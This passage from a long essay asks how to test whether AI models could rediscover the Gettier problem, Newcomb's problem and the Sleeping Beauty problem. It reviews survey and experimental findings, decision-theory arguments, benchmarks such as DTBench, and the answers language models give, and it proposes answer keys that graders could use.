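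The wording of the second question may push people toward the philosophers' answer, but it can't fully explain the results, because participants in all four countries were much less likely to deny knowledge when the story was about a man looking at a red table in good light. A bigger limitation is that the results come from only 245 of the 521 participants. Machery and colleagues excluded anyone who thought the belief in any of the four stories was unjustified. This is reasonable, since Gettier's argument is about justified beliefs, but many of the people excluded may have had a stricter idea of justification than Gettier's, as do some of the philosophers who still accept the definition.

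In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017) gave the hospital story to 2,838 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages, and kept 2,230 in the analysis. When asked whether Paul knew or only thought he knew, a majority at 23 of the sites, usually between 70% and 90%, denied that he knew. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to show much. The plain question again gave mixed results. Most people in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon said that Paul knew, most people in Brazil, Britain, China and South Korea said that he didn't, and at many other sites there was no clear majority.

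The 2017 study also found that people who did best on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers had two to three times the odds of denying that Paul knew, compared with people who got every item wrong. This suggests that some of those who attributed knowledge to Paul had answered too quickly. But conscientious people were more likely to attribute knowledge to him, and nobody has a good explanation of why.

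A still larger study, the *Registered Replication Report* on a 2015 experiment by Turri and colleagues, points the same way. Its 4,724 participants, from 19 regions, were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in an ordinary case of justified true belief than in a Gettier-type case. This ratio alone doesn't show whether most of them denied knowledge in the Gettier-type cases.

The details of the story also affect whether people attribute knowledge. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey's *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities* examined the finding that people attribute knowledge less often when the evidence only appears to be informative. Bob's evidence was arguably genuine, since Jill really had driven a Buick, while the Mary Jones in the hospital's records had nothing to do with Paul's wife. Some of the paper's results were inconsistent with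 the effect being the same in India and the United States.

The experiments make it unlikely that step 6 is only a habit of Western philosophers. People who had probably never heard of Gettier made the same judgement in many languages, which is more independent support than agreement from more philosophers would be. But they made this judgement reliably only when the question separated knowing from feeling sure, so an answer key should also separate the two.

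### Precursors and the cutoff

The Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara described a case like Gettier's in the eighth century. He imagined someone who sees a dark cloud in the distance, takes it for smoke and concludes that there is a fire. There is a fire, lit to roast meat, but it isn't smoking yet, and the cloud is a swarm of insects attracted by the meat. Dharmottara was not discussing Ayer's definition, but his example shows that a person could think of such a case without modern logic or 20th-century epistemology. The target was therefore probably reachable from much older materials.

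Bertrand Russell's examples are a bigger problem for a test because they are in English. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he considered a man who believes that the late prime minister's last name began with a B. The belief is true, because the late prime minister was Henry Campbell-Bannerman, whose last name Russell took to be Bannerman. But the man believes it only because he thinks the late prime minister was Arthur Balfour. Russell said the man's belief isn't knowledge, and concluded that a true belief is not knowledge when someone deduces it from a false one.

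This example is very close to Gettier's. Like Smith, the man deduces a truth from a falsehood, and Russell's conclusion is nearly the repair that Clark proposed half a century later. But Russell doesn't suggest that the man had good evidence about Balfour. He was showing that true belief isn't enough for knowledge, and didn't ask whether justified true belief is. In *Human Knowledge* (1948) he came closer still, with a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. People usually have good reason to trust a clock, so this man's belief seems justified as well as true.

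Ayer and Chisholm published their definitions of knowledge several years after the stopped clock case appeared, but apparently neither saw it as a threat to his own definition. Finding a case may therefore have been easier than noticing which theory it refuted. If so, a system that describes a lucky true belief has done only part of what Gettier did.

*The Problems of Philosophy* was published before the cutoffs of both talkie and TypewriterLM, so it may be in either model's training data. TimeCapsuleLLM's cutoff is early enough to exclude the book, but the model is probably too weak for the task. To use a stronger model, a tester would have to remove Russell's book and any later discussions of it from the training data. If a model succeeded only when trained on the book, its success would show that it could extend Russell's point to a new definition, which is less than Gettier's achievement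 but not trivial.

The training data of a system with an early cutoff might also lack the definition the system is supposed to refute, that knowledge is justified true belief. In *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis* (2015), Julien Dutant argued that this definition became common only in the middle of the 20th century, though philosophers usually describe it as the standard view from Plato until 1963. He held that most earlier philosophers thought knowledge required something that guaranteed truth. Alvin Plantinga had earlier joked that the tradition almost seemed to have been created by Gettier's criticism of it.

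Gettier's own evidence doesn't settle whether the definition of knowledge as justified true belief was traditional. He cites Ayer and Chisholm with confidence, but says only that Plato "seems to be considering" such a definition in one dialogue and "perhaps" accepts one in another. He cites no one from the some 2,300 years between Plato and the other two, a long gap for a supposedly continuous tradition.

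If Dutant is right, the prompt will have to supply the definition. That would be fair, because Gettier had it too. But a system trained on older philosophy might reject the definition for a different reason. John Locke, for instance, distinguished knowledge, which is certain, from judgement, which relies on probability. A system that followed him would say that Smith's evidence about the Ford wasn't good enough for knowledge, whether or not Brown was in Barcelona. This objection is reasonable but isn't Gettier's, so the grader should record it as a separate success. The grader could then ask whether the three conditions would be enough for a less demanding kind of knowledge.

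### Language models on Gettier cases

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic study of whether language models attribute knowledge to people like Smith. Current models' answers would not mean much, because their training data includes Gettier's article and many explanations of it. A vintage model's answer would be more interesting. Paul's story would make sense to a reader in 1930 without the mobile phone and voicemail, and a tester could see whether the model attributed knowledge to him.

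*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) is the closest published work, and it tests models on producing counterexamples. Starting from a simple definition of a concept, one copy of a model looked for a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. The 20 concepts included knowing, lying and friendship. Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest model tested and also judged the results.

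Five people with philosophical training, including Drucker and Mahowald, checked 60 of the model's counterexamples. On average they accepted 32%, while Claude accepted 60%. For example, the model offered children's make-believe without fixed rules as a counterexample to one definition of a game. Claude accepted it, appealing to developmental psychologists, but four of the five people said that such play isn't a game. Any two of the human judges agreed with each other on between 57% and 78% of the items.

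Early counterexamples were much better than later ones. Claude, judging generously, accepted 69% of its own first attempts but only 17% to 30% of those from the sixth round onwards. In a longer experiment with a mixture of models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 but did not become more accurate after the first few rounds. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may produce fairly good definitions of knowing because philosophers have written so much about it. Newer models may do better throughout, but because of that literature, their success with this concept would not count as rediscovery.

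Two related studies give further reasons for caution. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* found that models' verdicts about free will were highly sensitive to framing and question order. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) cites evidence that models often fail to acknowledge a user's stated belief when it is false. A model that confuses what someone believes with what is true could fail on Smith's case without having any view about knowledge.

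Several people should grade each answer in a Gettier test. A model used as a judge might accept almost any story about a lucky guess, including ones where the character had no good evidence for the belief.

### The best key

The prompt should state the three conditions and ask whether they are enough for knowledge, without saying that they aren't. The core of the key could be:

If a person can be justified in believing something false, and is also justified in believing whatever she correctly deduces from it, then she can have a justified true belief that is true only by coincidence. If such a belief is not knowledge, then justified true belief is not enough for knowledge.

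Weatherson could accept this, and so could philosophers who use "justified" so strictly that Smith's belief doesn't qualify. They would each deny one of the "if" clauses. Someone who thinks knowledge has no analysis could accept it too.

To pass, a system should describe a specific case, explain how it meets each of the three conditions, and point out that the person's evidence has nothing to do with what makes the belief true. It should also say that the case is a problem for the definition, which Russell's readers seem to have missed. The case need not reuse Gettier's example of the Ford and Barcelona, or involve deduction. A stopped clock would be enough if the system explained why the person had good reason to trust it. A grader should neither require a repair to the definition nor give extra credit for one.

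## Newcomb's problem

Most philosophers who read Gettier's article agreed with him about Smith, but Newcomb's problem has divided its readers for more than half a century. Those readers still agree on what two common rules of choice imply in the problem, so a tester can put those implications in an answer key without saying which rule is right.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. A predictor studies you and forecasts what you will do. You then enter a room with two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that you would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor forecast that you would take both. Nobody can change the contents now. You know all this, and that the predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take two. Should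 you take only the closed box, or both?

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a shorter version, in which you get the closed box whatever you do and decide only whether to take the small sum as well.

### Two ways to calculate

If you take only the closed box, the predictor has probably foreseen this and put the million inside. If you take both, the predictor has probably foreseen that too. Using the probabilities that apply given each choice, the expected values are

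one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act with the higher value on this calculation, so it recommends one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) starts from the fact that your choice can't affect what is already in the closed box. Let p be your probability that the million is there. The expected values are then

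one box: p × $1,000,000

two boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever p is, provided that p is the same in both lines of the calculation. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) quotes David Lewis as saying that it is essential not to let these probabilities depend on the act.

The disagreement doesn't require a nearly perfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability r, one-boxing has the higher conditional value when

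r × $1,000,000 > (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

which means that r is above 0.5005. With a predictor who is right 51% of the time, EDT still recommends one box ($510,000 against $491,000). At 50.01% it recommends both ($500,900 against $500,100).

Causal decision theorists think they are maximizing expected utility, as one-boxers do, but with different probabilities. They would therefore object to describing this conflict as one between maximizing expected utility and dominance, the principle of choosing an act that does better however things stand. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes it this way, and Nozick's own presentation was similar. A key that used this description would suggest that only one-boxers maximize expected utility.

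### Details that change the advice

Neal lists 13 conditions that a scenario must meet to count as Newcomb's problem, and leaving some of them out would change what the theories recommend. For example, the scenario must give the predictor's accuracy separately for each choice, because an overall accuracy of 99% is compatible with being wrong about every one-boxer. If 99 people in every 100 take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts two boxes for everyone is right 99% of the time, but every one-boxer leaves with nothing. EDT would then agree with CDT that you should take both. Neal traces the point to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued in 1975 that the usual description left the solution indeterminate.

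What you know about yourself can also change what EDT advises. If a gene causes both lung cancer and a craving to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, EDT seems to advise against smoking, because smoking would be evidence that you have the gene. But if you have noticed the craving, smoking may be no further evidence of the gene, and then EDT permits it. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. It would also apply to Newcomb's problem if the predictor worked by detecting an inclination you could feel. Neal excludes such cases by requiring that nothing you know about yourself should change how accurate you expect the prediction to be, given your choice.

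Some philosophers think no real situation meets these conditions. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, calls the problem science fiction, and J. L. Mackie thought no conceivable situation would fit the whole specification. Neal replies that people's choices probably follow statistical patterns, and that a predictor who used these patterns could be accurate enough to make the theories disagree. That is plausible when the accuracy threshold is 50.05%.

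Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate your thoughts in detail, and that you could not then tell whether you were the person or the simulation. If you might be the simulation, your choice might determine what goes into the box, so CDT would recommend taking only that box. Neal uses CDT throughout, but takes two boxes in the realistic scenarios and one in this scenario. If he is right, an answer key that lists two boxes as CDT's only recommendation would be wrong for some predictors.

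### The case for each choice

Two-boxers often ask you to imagine a friend who can see into the closed box and wants you to be rich. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she hopes you will take both boxes. You know her advice without asking, so it seems perverse to ignore it.

The one-boxer's best reply is that arguments of this form can mislead. A lazy student might reason that he will either pass the exam or fail it, and that in either case he will be happier if he hasn't spent the week revising. He wrongly ignores the connection between revising and passing. Two-boxers answer that revising causes people to pass, whereas leaving the $1,000 doesn't cause the other box to contain $1 million. Both sides agree that the argument fails when the act causally affects the state of the world, but they disagree about whether it also fails when the connection isn't causal.

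One-boxers have a blunter argument, which they usually put to two-boxers as a question: "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Suppose 100 people take one box, 100 take both, and the predictor is right about 99 in each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box full | 99 people get $1,000,000 each | 1 person gets $1,001,000 |
| Closed box empty | 1 person gets nothing | 99 people get $1,000 each |
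| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if someone rewards people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. In each of the first two rows of the table, the two-boxers got $1,000 more than the one-boxers who faced the same closed box. The one-boxers were richer on average because nearly all of them faced full boxes, and none of the 99 poor two-boxers could have left with $1 million by choosing differently.

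A one-boxer can say that it is no accident that one-boxers faced the full boxes, and that it would be odd for a theory of rational choice to leave its followers so predictably poor. But this brings back the original disagreement, because to compare average wealth you have to decide whether to compare yourself with everyone who makes a given choice or only with people whose closed box has the same contents as yours. Lewis, a two-boxer, thought the argument had reached a standoff in which each side could consistently keep its view.

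There is more agreement about what to do before the prediction. Suppose you could take a pill that would turn you into a one-boxer before the predictor examines you. CDT recommends taking it, since doing so would make the predictor more likely to put the million in the box. Once the prediction has been made, CDT recommends taking both boxes if you still can. A tester could use this as a separate conditional result, because it follows from CDT.

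### How philosophers vote

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 31.2% of the 1,071 people who answered the question favoured one box, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 30.8% gave other responses. Another 714, or 40% of everyone in the survey, skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with it. The survey shows that many philosophers find each answer plausible, but it gives little reason to put either in an answer key.

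Decision theorists are less divided. Of the 48 who answered, about 35 (73%) favoured two boxes and ten (21%) favoured one. Among those who took a side, 78% favoured two boxes, compared with 55.6% in the whole profession. As with philosophers of religion, selection may explain part of this majority, and students of decision theory will probably learn it from two-boxers.

Users of LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, have also discussed the problem at length, and they reached the opposite verdict. A test question quoted in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* cites a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 users, in which one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. Many of them had learned about the problem from the same few writers, so their agreement is no more independent than that of the decision theorists. A tester who relied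 on specialists would have to decide which group counted as specialists, and that choice would largely determine the answer key.

### Functional decision theory

Many LessWrong one-boxers reject EDT as well as CDT. They prefer functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, building on earlier proposals such as Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009. FDT treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which may be computed in more than one place. The agent chooses the output that would lead to the best results if every computation of the function produced it. A predictor who simulates you is computing your function, so FDT recommends one box. In the smoking case, your decision has no such connection with your genes, so FDT lets you smoke.

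FDT can also differ from both older theories. Derek Parfit imagined a traveller stranded in a desert and a driver who is good at reading faces. The driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her once they arrive. Paying brings him no further benefit once he is in town, so he will not pay if he follows CDT or EDT. If the driver foresees this, she leaves him in the desert. A traveller who follows FDT will pay, so he gets the lift.

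William MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT, from 2019, uses two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill you painfully if you take that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion simulated you, predicted that you would take the right box, and therefore put the bomb in the left one. Under FDT, you should still take the left box. Defenders of FDT correctly point out that an agent who follows this policy will almost never see a bomb and will nearly always save $100, but an agent who does see the bomb will die by following it.

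MacAskill also thinks FDT gives too much importance to how the predictor works. If the predictor just goes by where people grew up, because one-boxing is more common in some places, she isn't computing your function, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. FDT may therefore give the same advice as CDT in Neal's realistic scenarios. FDT's advice also depends on claims about what would be true if a function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of such claims.

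*The Journal of Philosophy* published a version of FDT in 2020, but its supporters are still mostly people connected with LessWrong and AI safety research. FDT would therefore be a poor choice for an answer key. A tester could instead use a narrower claim, such as that people disposed to pay Parfit's driver do better on average than people who aren't, if the driver can tell them apart. MacAskill could accept this claim, because he denies only that it shows that paying is rational.

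### A dataset that separates knowledge from opinion

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theory researcher, and several colleagues released multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what a predictor or a similar agent will do. To test language models without assuming that either theory was correct, they separated capability questions, which have answers that every side should accept, from attitude questions, on which decision theorists disagree.

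The current version, DTBench, has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions himself, and a second expert checked every answer. Only the capability questions count towards a model's score, and random guessing would give 40%.

The case of the predictor with 50.01% accuracy, which is not from the dataset, shows how such a question can work. If asked what EDT recommends in that case, a system that had merely learned to associate EDT with one-boxing would say one box. The correct answer is two boxes, and both Neal and Ahmed could grade the system's answer. If the system were asked what it would do itself, the question would be about its attitude.

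The 2024 study found that attitudes varied a good deal between models, and that more capable models tended to favour EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic found the same correlation when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. The capability questions are now easy for the strongest models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly.

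Most of the questions were original, so that score is good evidence that the model can apply these theories to unfamiliar cases. It doesn't show that the model could have come up with the theories, because its training data must have included many explanations of them. Rediscovery tests can still use questions written in the same way.

Even with this design, the answers to some attitude questions don't reveal which theory a model prefers. Emery Cooper, who checked the capability questions, has discussed examples. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the model must decide whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But Cooper points out that a supporter of EDT could give the same answer, because the question is also about what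 an assistant owes its user.

Opus 4.7 also chose the equivalent of not smoking in a question modelled on the smoking case. Cooper thinks that, because of the tickle defence, EDT recommends the equivalent of smoking there. A grader who rejected that defence would have scored the answer as agreeing with EDT. Attitude scores can therefore depend on disputes about what a theory implies, as well as on which theory the model accepts.

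Another benchmark, from Cooper and colleagues, avoids verdicts in a different way. It tests whether models rate arguments as experts do, using 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts on subjects that include decision theory. For about 50 of the arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. A tester could grade a model's case for one-boxing this way without deciding whether one-boxing is right. The method still relies on the raters' judgement, and Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments.

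### What models choose

In informal tests, current models nearly always take one box. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, jacktlab quotes one-boxing answers from Qwen3 and two DeepSeek models. Each answer seems to come from a single run, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of the post had seen one of these models change its answer to a different philosophical question between attempts. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports similar agreement and suggests that models may be repeating what people who discuss decision theory online tend to say.

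LessWrong's influence is easier to see when researchers ask models which decision theory is correct than when they ask whether to take one box or two. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. FDT has far less support among academic decision theorists.

Later training can change a model's attitude too. The same research note describes an experiment with the model Kimi K2.6 in a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets one point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains two points and the cooperator loses one. Kimi was told that the other player was a copy of itself. An agent that follows EDT will generally cooperate, because its choice is evidence about what its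 copy will do. CDT recommends defecting, because that earns one point more than cooperating whatever the copy does.

The researchers sampled groups of answers, scored each one by how well its choice did on average against the others in its group, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average, which defectors could never fall below. After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory, though the researchers had given it no new argument for CDT. On DTBench, 24 of its answers went from matching only EDT to matching only CDT, and two went the other way. The researchers chose a simple setup to make the effect easy to find, so training for commercial models may have much less influence. A tester should still find out whether a system was trained on such games before treating its answer as a discovery.

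Models also differ in how they act when playing a game. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven of ten runs, and never cooperated above 80%. A tester's verdict can therefore depend strongly on which model they choose.

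### Writing the target

Nozick's article has a clear publication date, but Newcomb thought of the problem around 1960, so a careful cutoff would be earlier than that. The ideas needed to come up with it were probably available long before. Some Calvinists believed that God had already chosen whom to save, and that a godly life was a sign of being chosen but couldn't bring about salvation. A believer tempted to sin faced much the same choice as someone deciding whether to take one box or both. Expected values go back to the 17th century, so even the training data of a vintage model with a 1930 cutoff could include all the necessary ideas.

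Such a model might still not see that the parts add up to a problem about rational choice. If the prompt describes the boxes, the model only has to work out the two calculations. It would be a better test to ask whether a person should always choose the act that gives the best expected results, supposing that he does it. The model would then have to think of a case where that rule is questionable. The core of the key could be:

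An act can be evidence about a state of the world that it cannot affect. Such an act can have a higher expected value than the alternative if we use the probability of that state given each act, but a lower one if we use the same probability for every act.

This statement describes the two calculations without naming EDT or CDT. A philosopher who thinks EDT permits smoking can therefore accept it, and so can Neal, who thinks CDT sometimes recommends taking one box. Mackie could accept it too, because it doesn't claim that Newcomb's predictor is possible. The statement leaves out FDT, which came much later.

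To pass, a system should describe a specific case, explain why the act is evidence about the state without affecting it, and show that the two calculations favour different acts. The case could equally use a predictor, a gene or a copy of the agent. A system that used predestination should also pass, but the tester should repeat the test without the theological texts. The system's grade should not depend on which act it prefers.

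## The Sleeping Beauty problem

The dispute over Newcomb's problem also affects a puzzle that seems to involve no choice. On Sunday, researchers put a volunteer, Beauty, to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget it and go back to sleep. She knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Philosophers call this confidence her credence in heads, and the two main answers are one half and one third.

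The puzzle came out of work on forgetful decision-makers. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, but can't tell the exits apart or remember how many he has passed. Getting home is worth 4 to him, the first exit leads somewhere disastrous (0), and driving past both leads to a motel (1). He can't plan to take only the second exit, so unless he randomises, his best plan is to keep driving. But once he reaches an exit, he thinks there is an even chance that it is the second, and turning off then seems to be worth 2, so he wants to abandon his plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

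A later example in the same article has the same structure as Beauty's case. Elga (2000) brought the problem to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, where he argued for one third. He credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff.

### Elga's one third and Lewis's one half

When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), and tails and Tuesday (T2). Elga's argument uses two equalities.

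1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. The two days would seem exactly alike to her, so she would have no reason to favour either. Therefore P(T1) = P(T2).
2. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. Suppose she learned that it was Monday. The coin would be a fair one that nobody had tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. Therefore P(H1) = P(T1).
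3. The three probabilities are equal and add up to 1, so P(H1) = 1/3.

Elga admits it is strange that Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing she didn't expect and has not yet taken the drug. He explains that the day has become relevant to her credence, because on Monday she can't rule out that it is Tuesday, and if it were Tuesday the coin must have landed tails. His answer also conflicts with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. In the form Elga discusses, the principle requires a person who is certain what her credence will be tomorrow to adopt it today, unless she expects new information or a mental lapse. Elga concludes that the principle is false.

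David Lewis, whose triviality proof appeared earlier, replied in 2001 that Beauty's credence should stay at 1/2 because she has no new evidence about the coin. He accepted Elga's first equality, which makes T1 and T2 worth 1/4 each. But then her credence in heads, given that it is Monday, is

P(H1) / (P(H1) + P(T1)) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

If the toss is on Monday night and someone tells her beforehand that it is Monday, she should be two-thirds confident that the fair coin will land heads. Lewis accepted this too. He thought that learning it was Monday gave her evidence about the future, namely that she was not yet in it.

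This is hard to accept, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed in 2008 that a bookmaker could exploit it. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that pays her $30 on tails and costs her $30 on heads. On Monday, the bookmaker tells her the day and offers a bet that pays her $20 on heads and costs her $40 on tails. Each bet is fair by her credence at the time, but if she takes both, she loses $10 in total however the coin lands.

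Other halfers (supporters of one half) avoid this loss by keeping Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. *Putting a Value on Beauty*, a chapter of Briggs's MIT thesis, states their view as a Halfer Rule. Beauty first rules out the courses of events that conflict with her evidence, and only then divides her credence among the times it might be. She wakes on Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails, so learning that it is Monday rules out neither outcome.

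Briggs objects that, under this rule, details with no bearing on the coin can change Beauty's credence in heads. Suppose a second fair coin decides whether her room is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse, and she wakes in a red room. This excludes only one of the four combinations of tosses, heads with a blue Monday, because after tails she sees a red room on one day or the other. The first coin landed heads in one of the three remaining combinations, so her credence in heads drops to 1/3, as it would have if the room had been blue. It is hard to see why noticing the colour of the room should matter so much.

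### Counting awakenings

Suppose the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times. The coin will land heads in about 500 runs, with one awakening each, and tails in about 500, with two awakenings each.

| | Heads | Tails | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 | 500 | 1/2 |
| Awakenings | 500 | 1,000 | 1/3 |

Thirders often appeal to the second row. If Beauty said "tails" every time she woke, she would be right at two thirds of her awakenings. Halfers accept every number in the table, so more runs can't settle which side is correct. They deny that her credence should match the share of awakenings, because a tails run gives her a second awakening without making the coin any more likely to land tails. Thirders reply that she is uncertain about this awakening, so awakenings are the right thing to count.

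Extreme versions of the problem don't settle the dispute either. *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare* (Groisman, 2008) describes a version in which Beauty is woken every day for a year after tails and only once after heads. The thirder's answer is then 1/366, and Groisman thinks one half becomes much harder to defend. A halfer could use the same example against thirders, since Beauty would be almost certain that a fair coin had landed tails just because she had woken up, which she knew would happen anyway.

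*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) argues that being awake is real information, and introduces an outsider, Prince Probability, who opens Beauty's sealed lab and sees whether she is awake. In a simple version, he visits on one of the two days without knowing which. Beauty would be awake on one of the two days after heads and on both after tails, so finding her awake should lower his credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. The example makes a good case for the Prince's answer, but a halfer can still object that he could have found Beauty asleep, while she could never have found herself asleep.

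Groisman thinks 1/2 and 1/3 are both correct because the question is ambiguous. He describes a machine that tosses a coin many times. It puts one green ball in a box after each heads and two red balls after each tails. The probability that it puts in a green ball on a given toss is 1/2, but the probability of drawing a green ball from the full box is about 1/3. Similarly, he says, Beauty can have a credence of 1/2 in heads when she considers the toss itself, and a credence of 1/3 that her current awakening is one that follows heads.

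This explains why both answers are tempting, but Groisman still sides with the thirders on the original problem, because he takes the researchers' question to be about Beauty's awakening. His analogy also depends on mixing the balls from many tosses. After a single toss, the box holds either one green ball or two red ones, and the chance of drawing a green ball is still 1/2. Beauty's experiment has only one toss, and none of her awakenings is selected at random.

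### Betting on the coin

Christopher Hitchcock tried to settle the question in 2004 with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The bookmaker sleeps and wakes on the same schedule as Beauty, so he never knows more than she does. On Sunday he offers her a bet that pays $15 on tails and costs $15 on heads. Each time they wake, he offers another that pays $10 on heads and costs $10 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 but loses $10 twice. She loses $5 overall either way. Yet a halfer seems to have no reason to refuse any of the bets, especially if the bookmaker adds a few cents to each.

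Briggs, developing a point from Frank Arntzenius, argues that a halfer would accept the waking bet only if she followed causal decision theory. Beauty can expect to choose the same way at every awakening, because her situation will seem identical each time. An evidential decision theorist therefore treats accepting now as evidence that she also accepts on the other day, which would double her loss after tails. For a halfer, the bet is then worth

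1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5,

and she turns it down. A causal decision theorist counts only what today's bet adds, so for her the value is 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $10 = $0, and the extra cents are enough to persuade her.

Briggs constructs a second Dutch book against evidential thirders. The Sunday bet pays $15 on heads and costs $15 on tails, and the waking bet costs $20 on heads and pays $5 on tails. Together, these bets also lose Beauty $5 whichever way the coin lands. The table gives the expected value of each waking bet, before the extra cents.

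| Decision theory and credence in heads | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, 1/2 | $0 | −$7.50 |
| Causal, 1/3 | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| Evidential, 1/2 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Evidential, 1/3 | −$10 | $0 |

Causal halfers and evidential thirders each accept one of the bets and lose money, while causal thirders and evidential halfers refuse both. Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. If that is right, nobody can use these bets to settle Beauty's credence without first settling the dispute between the two decision theories over Newcomb's problem.

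We can't even infer Beauty's credence from her bets, because a causal thirder and an evidential halfer will both bet on heads at each awakening only if they stand to win more than twice what they would lose. Hitchcock's argument assumes that Beauty's credence should match the odds she considers fair. In *When betting odds and credences come apart*, Bradley and Leitgeb (2006) make the related objection that it doesn't always have to.

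Later results complicate Briggs's pairing. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a variant of the problem in which evidential decision theorists lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. So evidential decision theory protects halfers from Hitchcock's bets but not from every Dutch book. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) gives Beauty a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run, and finds that thirders who use it avoid Dutch books but halfers who use it don't. This supports thirders only if the best probability to bet with is also the right degree of belief, which Bradley and Leitgeb question.

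### Confidence and the survey

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 27.7% of respondents answered one third, 18.7% answered one half and 53.6% gave some other response. Only 429 people answered the question, while another 702 skipped it or said they were not familiar enough with it. About 60% of those who chose one of the two numbers chose one third, but that group had only about 200 people.

The "other" group is far larger than it was for Newcomb's problem. Some respondents in it may think the question is ambiguous, and others may have another answer. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom 2007), for example, argues that halfers and thirders are both mistaken and proposes a hybrid view. The wording may also have contributed. The summary printed with the results mentions one waking after heads and two after tails but leaves out the drug, and without the drug Beauty would know on her first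 awakening that it was Monday.

Some writers are much more confident than these figures suggest. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that one third is right. The essayist uses this as an example of philosophical knowledge that nobody can directly verify, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another example. In March 2026, *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* defended one half. Bentham's Bulldog may still be right, since a person can know something that others dispute, but a grader who doesn't already share that confidence has no way to check the answer key.

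### What a grader could use

A safer key would state what the two sides agree on. The core could be:

When Beauty wakes, these three claims cannot all be true: her credence in heads is 1/2, her credence in heads given that it is Monday is 1/2, and her credence that it is Tuesday is above zero.

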